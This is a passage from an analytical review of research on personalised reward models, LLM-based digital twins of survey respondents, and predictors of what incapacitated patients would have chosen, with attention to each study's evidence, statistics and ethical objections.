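The screen-reader user supplied enough comparisons, but the system lacked other people to learn from. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks how varied a population has to be for this kind of model to learn efficiently. In each round of the paper's setting, a random user asks a question, sees a few candidate answers and picks one. The system then refits the shared features and everyone's weights. Kang measures failure by regret, which is how far the model's top-ranked answer falls short of the best answer for that user, added up over all rounds.

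The main theorem bounds total regret by a constant, however long the process runs, if users are diverse enough. The number of recorded comparisons needed to bring the expected error below ε grows only with log(1/ε).

Diversity matters because a choice by user i gives information only about λ_i · φ. Users' choices cannot reveal an error in φ in a direction to which no user gives any weight. Kang therefore requires the users' weights to span every direction in which an error could change somebody's best answer. This condition is met if the weights vary in as many independent directions as there are features.

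For example, suppose everyone in the data who wants more formality also wants more length, in the same proportion. A model can then learn only the sum of the two from their choices, which does them no harm because they care only about the sum. But a newcomer who wants formal, short answers needs a model that can separate formality from length, and it can't learn to do that from the others' choices. A few annotators who share the newcomer's combination of tastes would fix this. What a system can learn about one person from a few comparisons therefore depends on who else is in the data. The newcomer example goes a little beyond the theorem, which covers a fixed, finite set of users, but Kang compares the condition to results on transfer learning, where the training tasks must cover the directions that a later task requires.

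Kang also proves that without diversity, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and therefore calls the condition necessary as well as sufficient. But the logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so a system could still learn without diversity, making mistakes less and less often but never stopping entirely. The necessity result may also add less than it seems to, because Kang assumes that each user's best answer beats the alternatives by at least a fixed margin. If two candidate models give every user nearly the same rewards, the same answers should be best under both, so the case without diversity may be impossible under the paper's assumptions.

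Those assumptions leave out the people who are hardest to serve. Kang assumes that the shared features fit every user's reward exactly, which excludes people like the screen-reader user. The assumptions also exclude people who change their minds, because each user's weights are fixed, and people who are torn between answers, because each question must have a clear best answer for each user. Choices must also follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to several options. In Kang's simulations, errors cluster early and then become rare, as the theorem predicts, but the simulated users satisfied the assumptions and were diverse by design.

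### Whether personal weights improve predictions

Results on real data are mixed. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained several personalised reward models and an ordinary pooled one on the same three datasets, then tested them on users not in the training data.

| Dataset | Pooled model | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR: summaries, with two contrasting styles | 73.7% | 87.0% (PAL) |
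| PRISM: people's choices in their own chats with AI models | 77.9% | 74.3% (PReF) |
| Pref-LaMP: titles that researchers gave their papers | 85.0% | 85.0% (a variant of LoRe) |

Personalisation clearly helped on TL;DR, where users differed in one simple way and each training user supplied about 2,100 comparisons. On PRISM, where each training user supplied about 22, every personalised method did worse than the pooled model. The PRISM figures in the table use one test comparison per user. On the full test set the pooled model still did best, but by a smaller margin (64.5% against 62.7%). Pref-LaMP may be a poor test of taste, because the rejected title belongs to a paper on a similar subject, so a model may be able to choose by checking which title fits the abstract.

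Some earlier successes on PRISM are weaker than they looked. Rezk and colleagues found that the PReF experiments used PRISM preferences that GPT-4o-mini had simulated from descriptions of the users. The simulated data had exactly 50 users for each pair of answers, whereas real PRISM users hardly ever judge the same pair. Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the code released with *LoRe*. It put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected answers, so a model could identify the preferred answer without learning anything about preferences. Correcting the error cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

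Eldagla and colleagues then ran a more direct test. Their model splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, so they could delete the deviations and measure the change in accuracy. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, another large dataset that records who made each choice. On 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for users with at least 250 comparisons. On both datasets, another user's fitted preferences predicted a person's choices about as well as that person's own did.

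New users gained nothing either. The shared part alone predicted their choices 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% when weights were fitted to 5 comparisons and 66.1% when they were fitted to 50.

A result like this could mean that the method can't detect personal preferences, so the researchers planted some. They altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite tastes, and the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per user. The method can therefore find strong preferences that fit its formula, as the planted ones were built to do. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real people may differ in weaker ways or in ways that their representation doesn't capture. They took their description of each answer from a frozen, existing reward model, which may have kept little information about how people's preferences differ. The original result could therefore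 mean either that people's preferences are much alike or that they differ in ways the features don't capture.

Lee and colleagues report the most encouraging figures. On new PRISM users, their method scored 61.6%, against 60.2% for the pooled model. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, its lead was 4.6 points when preferences were most diverse. In the same experiments, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all did worse than the pooled model on new PersonalLLM users, which confirms part of what Rezk and colleagues reported. Careful treatment of uncertainty seems to help somewhat, but the gain on real conversations is small so far.

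### A benchmark with one question per user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reward model tested scored only 75.94%. The benchmark does not measure the upper limit of personalisation.

It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged almost 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5.

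In the main comparison, Ma and colleagues withheld the users' profiles from nearly all the models, because ordinary reward models aren't trained to read them. The 75.94% is Gemini-3-Flash's score in one of three subject areas, lifestyle and personal development, and it had no information about the user beyond the question. The score therefore measures how often a general sense of quality matches a particular person's criteria. The agreement is well above chance because some criteria are things most people would want, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor about a problem at work. The score may also be inflated because Gemini-3-Flash was judging answers it had written.

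With one question per user, there are also no earlier comparisons for fitting that user's weights. Ma and colleagues had to rebuild the personalised methods for this setting. For PAL, they replaced the individual weights with a network that predicts them from a written profile. PAL's scores of 49% to 51% without a profile are therefore weak evidence of how well it works for a user with a history.

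When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. A model can therefore apply written criteria almost perfectly, and the hard part is finding out what the user wants. The user's past questions helped only partly. Adding them to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate, but using a separate model to turn them into likely criteria usually restored the lost accuracy and often improved on it.

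### Better scores and the same answers

A reward model that predicts choices more accurately may not give the user better text. On Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to steer a language model as it wrote a title, then measured how many words the result shared with the title the researcher had chosen. The pooled reward model had ranked titles with 85% accuracy and *LoRe* with 66%. With the largest language model they tried, the overlap scores were 45.96 for the pooled model and 45.97 for *LoRe*.

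Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. The model with the lowest accuracy on their benchmark ranked second at picking answers. Their benchmark still predicted the quality of the selected answers better than two earlier benchmarks did, but the rank correlation was only 0.26.

In the experiment with titles, Rezk and colleagues got better results from a simpler method, which used no reward model and put a few relevant examples of each researcher's past preferences into the language model's prompt. The overlap rose to 48.9, from 45.5 when the model had no personal information. The examples therefore contained useful information about each researcher, and the language model could use it without first reducing that person to eight weights.

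## Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a language model given data about a real person, sometimes hours' worth, and asked to answer as that person would. This data can include far more than a few examples of past preferences. Researchers can ask the person and the twin the same question, then replace the twin's data with a few demographic facts and ask it again. Comparing how closely each of the twin's answers matches the person's shows how much detailed data about someone adds to knowing their demographic group.

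### How researchers build a twin

Most twins need no training, so researchers can use the same model for everyone. They put each person's file into the model's context (the text it reads before answering), followed by an instruction to answer as that person and a new question with its response options.

Each file in *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues collected, holds one person's answers to 500 questions: 14 on demographics, 279 from personality tests, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences such as patience, 48 from experiments on biased judgement and 40 from a pricing study. Respondents spent an average of 145 minutes answering them.

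Other digital twins are based on interviews. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the source of the survey predictions mentioned earlier, an AI interviewer asked participants for their life stories and their views on current issues. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words, and each twin reads its participant's whole transcript every time it answers.

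### Nineteen new studies

The largest test so far comes from a team based mainly at Columbia University. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the *Twin-2K-500* panel and gave the same questions to their digital twins. The researchers registered their plans in advance, including 164 outcomes to compare, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Many of the questions were new, because a model may have been trained on descriptions of well-known experiments. *Science Advances* has since published the study (Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*).

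Peng and colleagues used two main measures, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They calculated the correlation separately for each outcome to measure whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

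| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full file of about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full file improved accuracy by 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. Its advantage over 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlations separate the files more clearly, but 0.197 is still weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The model with no information scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

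### Why accuracy says little about who differs

Suppose five people answer 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6 on a 7-point scale. A model that always answers 4 is wrong by 2 points for two of them and right for the other three. Its average error is 0.8 points, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6, or 0.867. The model gets this high score without any information that distinguishes one person from another.

Another model answers 3, 5, 5, 5 and 7. It puts everyone in the right order, so its correlation is a perfect 1. But each answer is one point too high, so its accuracy is 0.833, lower than that of the model that always answers 4.

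One of the Columbia studies, which asked people how much they felt a lack of control, had a similar result. Using the full file instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A company can use a ranking like this to find the customers most likely to accept an offer, but an assistant that has to accept or refuse for one customer also needs the predicted level to be right.

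Predictions that correlate only weakly with people's answers can't be much more accurate than guessing the average for everyone. At a correlation of 0.2, even with the best possible scaling, their typical (root-mean-square) error is only 2% smaller than that of guessing the average.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from people.

The main problem is insufficient individuation, which means that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When the model had a person's full file, its answers were on average closer to the ones it gave with no file than to the person's own. The average distances were 0.175 and 0.252, on a scale from 0 to 1.

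The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were only 0.132 away from those of twins built from demographics, so most of the file seems to have made little difference. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics even when given hundreds of more personal answers.

These distances are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they look, because a good prediction from weak evidence should stay close to the average, as in partial pooling. If the correlation is 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as people do. Twins that varied as much as people would then have a mean squared error 60% larger than a model that guessed the average for everyone. Peng and colleagues suggest measuring progress by how closely the twins match the human spread, which makes sense for simulating a population but could make predictions about one person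 worse. The better evidence of stereotyping is that twins given the full file were about as accurate as twins given only demographics. The correlation did rise from 0.145 to 0.197 with the full file, which shows that the twins made some use of the rest of it.

The remaining distortions affect some people or topics more than others. The twins showed representation bias, meaning that they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They also showed ideological biases, including a more favourable view of technology. For example, they accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they modelled and found targeted advertising less intrusive. The twins were also more likely to think that people are fair and can be trusted. An assistant with these biases would misjudge someone who distrusts hiring algorithms, and its errors would tend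 to go in the same direction for everybody.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins were nearly perfect on factual questions that the people they modelled often got wrong. They also did not show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. Twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably in their training data, but none in a new version.

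Researchers in St Petersburg interviewed 645 people and asked five models to predict 38 psychological measures, according to the Russian CNews report *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*. The predictions were too flattering, overestimating kindness and honesty and underestimating narcissism and materialism. The models did best on traits people discuss fairly openly, such as religiosity and extraversion, and had more trouble with hidden anxiety, less obvious motives and ideas about justice. Unspoken wishes are probably closer to the traits the models had trouble with.

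### How interview twins can score 0.83

The interview study seems to show the opposite. Park and colleagues report a normalised accuracy of about 0.83 for twins built from interviews and 0.86 for twins that also had survey answers, compared with 0.74 for twins built from demographics. (The 92% mentioned earlier comes from another version of the paper.) Both sets of results can be right, because the two teams measured different things.

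Normalised accuracy is accuracy divided by the retest figure, so a score of 0.83 means that the interview twins matched 65.7% of people's answers. Always guessing the most common answer scores about 0.75. The demographic twins did no better, and the interview twins closed about a third of the gap between 0.75 and 1. Toubia and colleagues' original twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.88 on questions held back from the *Twin-2K-500* survey. When Peng and colleagues built twins of the same panel and tested them on new studies, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2.

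The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, while Park and colleagues correlated them across questions for each person. Suppose one person rates three statements 7, 4 and 2, and another rates them 5, 4 and 1. A twin that answers 6, 4 and 2 for both has a correlation above 0.95 with each of them, because both people like the first statement most and the third least. Its correlation across people counts as zero, because it gives both people the same answers. A twin can therefore get a high correlation across questions by predicting which statements are popular.

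In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. On the *Twin-2K-500* tasks, correlations across questions were medium to large. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance, even though the models' average accuracy was 68% to 72%.

The survey questions in the interview study also overlapped more with the information the twins were given. Someone who tells an interviewer "I don't work because I am disabled" has already answered a survey question about employment. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, then rescored the twins without the 100 questions that a model could most often answer by looking something up in the transcript. The interview twins' score fell from 0.83 to 0.80 and the demographic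 twins' score rose from 0.71 to 0.73, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 7. Twins built from a short paragraph that people had written about themselves reached 0.75, only 5 points below the twins built from two-hour interviews.

Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one where they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In the first version of the analysis, interview twins had no clear advantage in these games, and their errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of demographic twins.

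### A German panel with a higher correlation

The best recent correlations across people come from Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). They built twins of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, and tested them on 183 questions. One of their models had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.66 with no information about the person, 0.706 with demographics, and 0.762 with the person's whole file of more than 700 answers. Its correlation rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with the whole file. The best set-up for correlation reached 0.590, three times the Columbia average, and the best set-up for accuracy reached 0.788.

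This is good evidence that a large file can add a lot to a type. Accuracy also improved more where improvement was most needed, rising by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest for the model without a file and by 2.2 points on the easiest third.

Kinzinger and Hartmann think their panel contains more information about what distinguishes people. Another likely reason is that they drew the test questions at random from the same pool as the questions in the file, after removing near-duplicates. Someone's answers about rent, household and work narrow the possible answers to other questions about housing and income. Only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. More than a fifth were about migration and integration, and many of the rest concerned housing and employment. The twins were therefore mostly reconstructing people's circumstances, which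 can be very predictable even when their wishes are not.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a narrower success of the same kind using *Twin-2K-500*. Its system learns which survey answers matter for a pricing task and transfers to new people and products within that task, but the paper does not claim that it transfers to other kinds of question.

### People far from the average

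Average scores can also hide which people a twin imitates poorly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the results with the models' answers without the posts and with random draws from the scores of a large population.

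GPT-4's average error on openness, which is scored from 1 to 5, was 0.50, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4 without the posts and 0.68 for the random draws. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, for whom it did worse than the random draws. The group was very open, with a median of 4.25, so a tendency to describe everyone as open probably suited most of them.

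The researchers also gave the models each person's actual personality scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match those scores. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Missing information can't explain the other models' failure here, because the prompt contained the scores.

Twins can also be too consistent. Zhang and Ma tested whether each question in a personality inventory reflected the underlying trait as strongly in twins as in people. None of the comparisons passed, and the difference was significant on more than half the questions, often because the twins' answers followed the trait more closely. A real person may be punctual and tidy but careless with money, whereas a twin is more likely to be conscientious about all three. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports a related problem. The models'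 internal representations of different people became more alike as the researchers added attributes to the descriptions, and longer prompts alone did not explain this.

### Better models, fine-tuning and more text

If the shortfall is a practical limit, better models or more data should reduce it. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, along with a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on *Twin-2K-500*. None of these did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned to predict human behaviour in experiments, did worse.

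Those models are now well behind the best available, and some distortions seem to be smaller in newer models. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 classic effects from psychology, while the other models reproduced between 5 and 7. But that might be because its training data included more about the experiments, so the result is weak evidence that it predicts individuals better.

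Results on fine-tuning are mixed outside surveys too. *Who are you?* (2026) describes two earlier efforts to imitate particular people in chat. In one, fine-tuning worked better than prompting. In the other, fine-tuning captured people's everyday style better than methods that looked up relevant records, but did worse on their opinions and preferences, which matter more to someone whose twin is acting for them.

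Adding more text of the same kind soon helps very little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, normalised accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 in the first version of their analysis. In the German study, the last quarter of the questions added less than 0.01 to the average correlation. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, relevance mattered more than volume, and the answers most closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as the full file.

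Organizing a person's survey answers by type can help a model predict their choices slightly better. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model sort each of 100 people's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences and priorities. Compared with the raw answers, this raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points on two small GPT-5.4 models, mostly in the pricing study, and most of the gain came from adding the preferences and priorities. In the most ambitious version, they told the model to infer as much as it could and to note conflicts between what people said about themselves and what they chose, instead of averaging the two. This did not improve accuracy significantly over simply sorting the stated answers.

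Twins also have trouble predicting change over time. Zhang and Ma used data from people followed through the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the models the date and information about what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised the period, but their predictions did not consistently improve.

### How much the file contains

A twin can fail because the model uses the file poorly or because the file doesn't contain the answer. To distinguish between these explanations, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model, XGBoost, on the same files. Unlike a twin, XGBoost needs other people's real answers to a new question before it can predict anyone's, so the researchers gave it up to 650 people's answers for each of 106 outcomes.

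XGBoost's average correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The twins had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, but they matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75. The language model was therefore using the file fairly well, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the file contains only limited information about these outcomes.

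That conclusion is plausible but not proven. XGBoost had 500 answers per person but only 650 people, so it may have missed patterns that a larger sample would reveal, and its score is not an upper limit on how well the file can predict new answers. Random inconsistency in people's answers and views they form only when they read the question also lower the highest possible correlation. Asking the same people the new questions again would show how much of the gap comes from answers that change.

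If two people have identical files but reliably answer a new question differently, no model that reads only those files can tell them apart. The files lack the necessary evidence, but researchers may be able to collect it if they can ask something closer to the new question, and the German and interview studies suggest that this works. The most helpful data are therefore the person's answers on nearly the same subject, but a twin is supposed to make collecting those answers unnecessary. An assistant can often ask its user directly, but that isn't possible for patients who can no longer answer, for whom some ethicists have proposed similar models.

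## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would have chosen

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when a key treatment decision had to be made. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes one such patient, S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Doctors revived her, but the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state (awake at times but with no sign of awareness) and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

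### Deciding as the patient would have decided

In many countries, whoever decides for S should follow the standard of substituted judgment and choose as she would have chosen herself. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, point out that this standard combines the question of what S would decide in these circumstances, if she were able to, with the moral claim that this would be the right decision. A predictor can help only with the question. Several objections to predictors concern the moral claim, so making predictors more accurate would not answer them.

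If a patient has left a clear instruction, it takes priority, whether they gave it in conversation or in an advance directive, a document that sets out what treatment someone would want if they lost capacity. Without one, doctors and relatives rely on substituted judgment, which means trying to infer the patient's wishes from their values, past choices and remarks. If they know nothing about these, they choose what would benefit the patient most. Funer and Hempeler call this order of priority widely accepted, but note that many people never write a directive and that directives are often too vague to settle a particular decision.

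### How often relatives guess wrong

Surrogates, most of them spouses or close relatives, decide for patients who can't. To test surrogates, researchers ask a healthy person what they would want in an imagined medical situation and ask the surrogate to predict the answer. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review of studies from 1966 to 2005 found surrogates were wrong about 32% of the time. Surrogates often assumed that the patient wanted what they would want themselves. According to Earp and colleagues, surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. Their overall accuracy can still be 68%, because nearly everyone gives the same answer to some questions, which makes those answers easy to predict.

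Meier and colleagues studied 667 people aged 50 and over who lived in Switzerland and had a partner in the same survey. Participants stated their own wishes and guessed their partner's. The survey included three questions about treatment:

| Question | Most common answer | Wrong guesses about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation if heart or breathing stops | Accept (63.3%) | 27.3% |
| Life-prolonging treatment if recovery of capacity is unlikely | Refuse (94.6%) | 8.4% |
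| Reduced awareness in exchange for relief from unbearable symptoms | Accept (59.1%) | 30.4% |

The other participants either guessed correctly or said they had no idea. On average they got about 1.9 of the three answers right. A stranger who gave the most common answer every time would have got about 2.2. Part of the difference comes from people who said they didn't know. If they had given the most common answer instead, the partners' average would also have been about 2.2. So on these questions, living with someone gave people little advantage over knowing what the Swiss population tends to want.

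The participants were more confident than this result justifies. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. Discussing end-of-life care may not help much, since earlier studies cited in the paper found that couples who had done so were not clearly more accurate.

The stranger's method is wrong every time for the 5.4% who would want life-prolonging treatment to continue, and acting on it would end their lives.

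### A predictor built from a population survey

Annette Rid and David Wendler, two bioethicists, proposed a more refined version of the stranger's method in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would ask a large sample of people about their age, gender, education, religion and other characteristics, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model that relates the characteristics to the choices. If a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer developed a chest infection and could no longer decide about intensive care, doctors would enter her details into the model. It would use the answers of thousands of similar people to estimate how likely she was to want intensive care.

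Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, serve as a weak default that applies unless a relative objects, or serve as a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. These uses would leave the family with very different amounts of freedom. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor might leave doctors and relatives morally or legally obliged to follow it, even if they thought something else was better for the patient.

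Most people seem to favour using preference predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people said that if a car accident left them unable to decide, they would want doctors to use a predictor, while 15.2% were against it. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 people with experience as surrogates were in favour.

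### A test on 1,811 Swiss adults

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working example with machine learning. Using data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of the European survey that Meier and colleagues analysed, they tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, a clinical model used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a personalised model added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation. They trained each model on four fifths of the people, predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been the test group.

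The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. In the study of couples, 63.3% of participants wanted resuscitation. In *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, which covers 1,430 people aged 58 and over from the same survey, 58.6% did. The samples are not identical, but these figures suggest that always predicting "resuscitate" would be right about 59% to 63% of the time. The best model improved on that by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

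This also means that the personal data can have added at most about 12 points, and less if demographics helped at all, because a demographic model that found no useful pattern could still give everyone the most common answer. The demographic model also predicted better than the partners did, so a model can outperform a person's partner without any information about that person's values.

Accuracy counts resuscitating someone who didn't want it and failing to resuscitate someone who did as equal errors, although their consequences differ. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people want resuscitation. If doctors always resuscitate, they make 400 errors, all of them unwanted resuscitations. A model that is right 70.6% of the time makes 294 errors, but if half of these are failures to resuscitate, 147 people who wanted resuscitation would die without it. Unwanted resuscitation can cause serious harm, but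 a patient who recovers can refuse further treatment. A hospital could therefore reasonably prefer to always resuscitate, even though that rule is less accurate.

### A model tuned on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed their personalised predictor in 2024, partly to answer critics who thought demographics were the wrong basis for such decisions. They would fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, using text by or about the patient. This could include emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also answer questions about imagined treatments while they were well, or make a series of choices designed to show how they trade one value against another. If someone had already lost capacity, relatives could supply information about the patient.

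The model would predict which treatment the patient would want and how sure they would be. It would also predict how they would want others to make the decision, for instance how much say their family should have. Developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history, for example, by training the model on them more often. In S's case, a population-based predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a model tuned on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

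Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who support personalised prediction, reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) and say that they have not yet finished a detailed prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) notes that no predictor of any kind has been successfully introduced into clinical practice. It attributes this to a design that assumes treatment preferences are the same in every setting and ignores timing and relationships.

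The 2026 reply cites the interview-based digital twins of Park and colleagues as evidence that the personalised version could work, and suggests that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The twins matched roughly 68% of the answers people actually gave, which is the same as the figure for surrogates. The two 68% figures are not directly comparable, because many of the survey questions had more than two possible answers, but they don't show that twins would do better than surrogates.

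In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) adds that those twins generated each answer with the interview transcript as input, whereas fine-tuning spreads information from the patient's text across the model's parameters. She expects fine-tuning to make predictions less accurate. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on treatment decisions.

### Group statistics and the individual

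Suppose only 10 of the 100 people at a concert bought tickets. Each person is 90% likely to have got in without paying, but few people think a court should find one of them liable on that basis alone. Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that a population-based predictor raises the same problem. He concludes that people who think courts should not rely on such evidence should also worry about relying on it for patients.

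Stephen John, another philosopher, objects to the categories a predictor uses. Earp and colleagues summarise the strong form of this view as holding that a decision for a formerly competent patient should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient did or would have taken into account. Hardly anyone would refuse a feeding tube because people of their age and education usually do, so age and education are not the patient's reasons for the decision, even if they may predict it well.

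Both objections appeal to the idea that people have a right to be treated as individuals. On an influential account by the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, this requires others to give reasonable weight to any available and relevant evidence of how someone has shaped their own life, and not to judge that person's choices in a way that disparages their ability to choose for themselves. On this account, doctors who ignored S's letters and relied on statistics about her age group would fail to treat her as an individual. If she had left no letters and nobody knew her views, using those statistics would not necessarily wrong her, provided that doctors treated the result as a probability and remained open to evidence that she was different.

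A calculation shows why this matters even when there is some personal evidence. Suppose 94.6% of people in S's position would refuse further treatment, as in the Swiss survey (which covered much older people). Before anyone says anything about her, the chance that she would want to continue is 5.4%. Her husband then says that she would. If relatives are right nine times in ten, whichever choice the patient would make, the chance rises to

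(0.054 × 0.9) / (0.054 × 0.9 + 0.946 × 0.1) ≈ 0.34

A predictor that combined the evidence correctly would still favour stopping the feeding, which would produce the fewest errors over many such cases. But in about a third of them the husband would be right, and the choices of strangers would have outweighed what he knew about his wife. A letter from S could reverse the result. If people who wanted to continue were 100 times as likely to write such a letter as people who didn't, the chance that she wanted to continue would be about 85%.

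If S could still talk, the missing evidence would be a practical limit, because we could get it by asking her a few questions. She can't, so if she left nothing that distinguishes her from someone with the opposite wish, the limit is evidential, and a better model can't remove it.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler have defended the population-based predictor against these objections. They argue, as Earp and colleagues report in the 2024 paper, that the predictor can supplement relatives' judgement without replacing it, and that it is most useful when there is no other way to find out what the patient wanted. They also question how strongly patients want relatives to decide, since only 21.8% still prioritised family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants.

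S's case also differs from a court case because it has no neutral outcome. A court that lacks good evidence can decline to find someone liable, and the law treats that as the proper default. Continuing to feed S is itself a decision about her, and may be one she would have hated. The objection from statistical evidence is therefore weakest when nothing is known about the patient and strongest when a prediction displaces something that is known about them. The objection counts against making the predictor a strong default, but not against using it to inform a discussion.

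Some patients might still object to the method itself. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that people have preferences about how others work out their wishes, and someone might not want a hospital to infer theirs from demographics or old social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that predictors should be voluntary and that people should be able to exclude sources. This works for people who consider the question before they become incapacitated. For someone who never did, justifying a predictor by citing the 78.9% who approve of them relies on another population average, and about one person in seven would have objected.

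### Whether a prediction needs the patient's reasons

Using personal data would address some of these objections, but not the complaint that a prediction without reasons is not the patient's judgement. Before they helped to build the Swiss predictor, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued that a language model couldn't understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. They thought that respect for the patient's autonomy depends on this understanding, which requires a rich experience of the person and their story.

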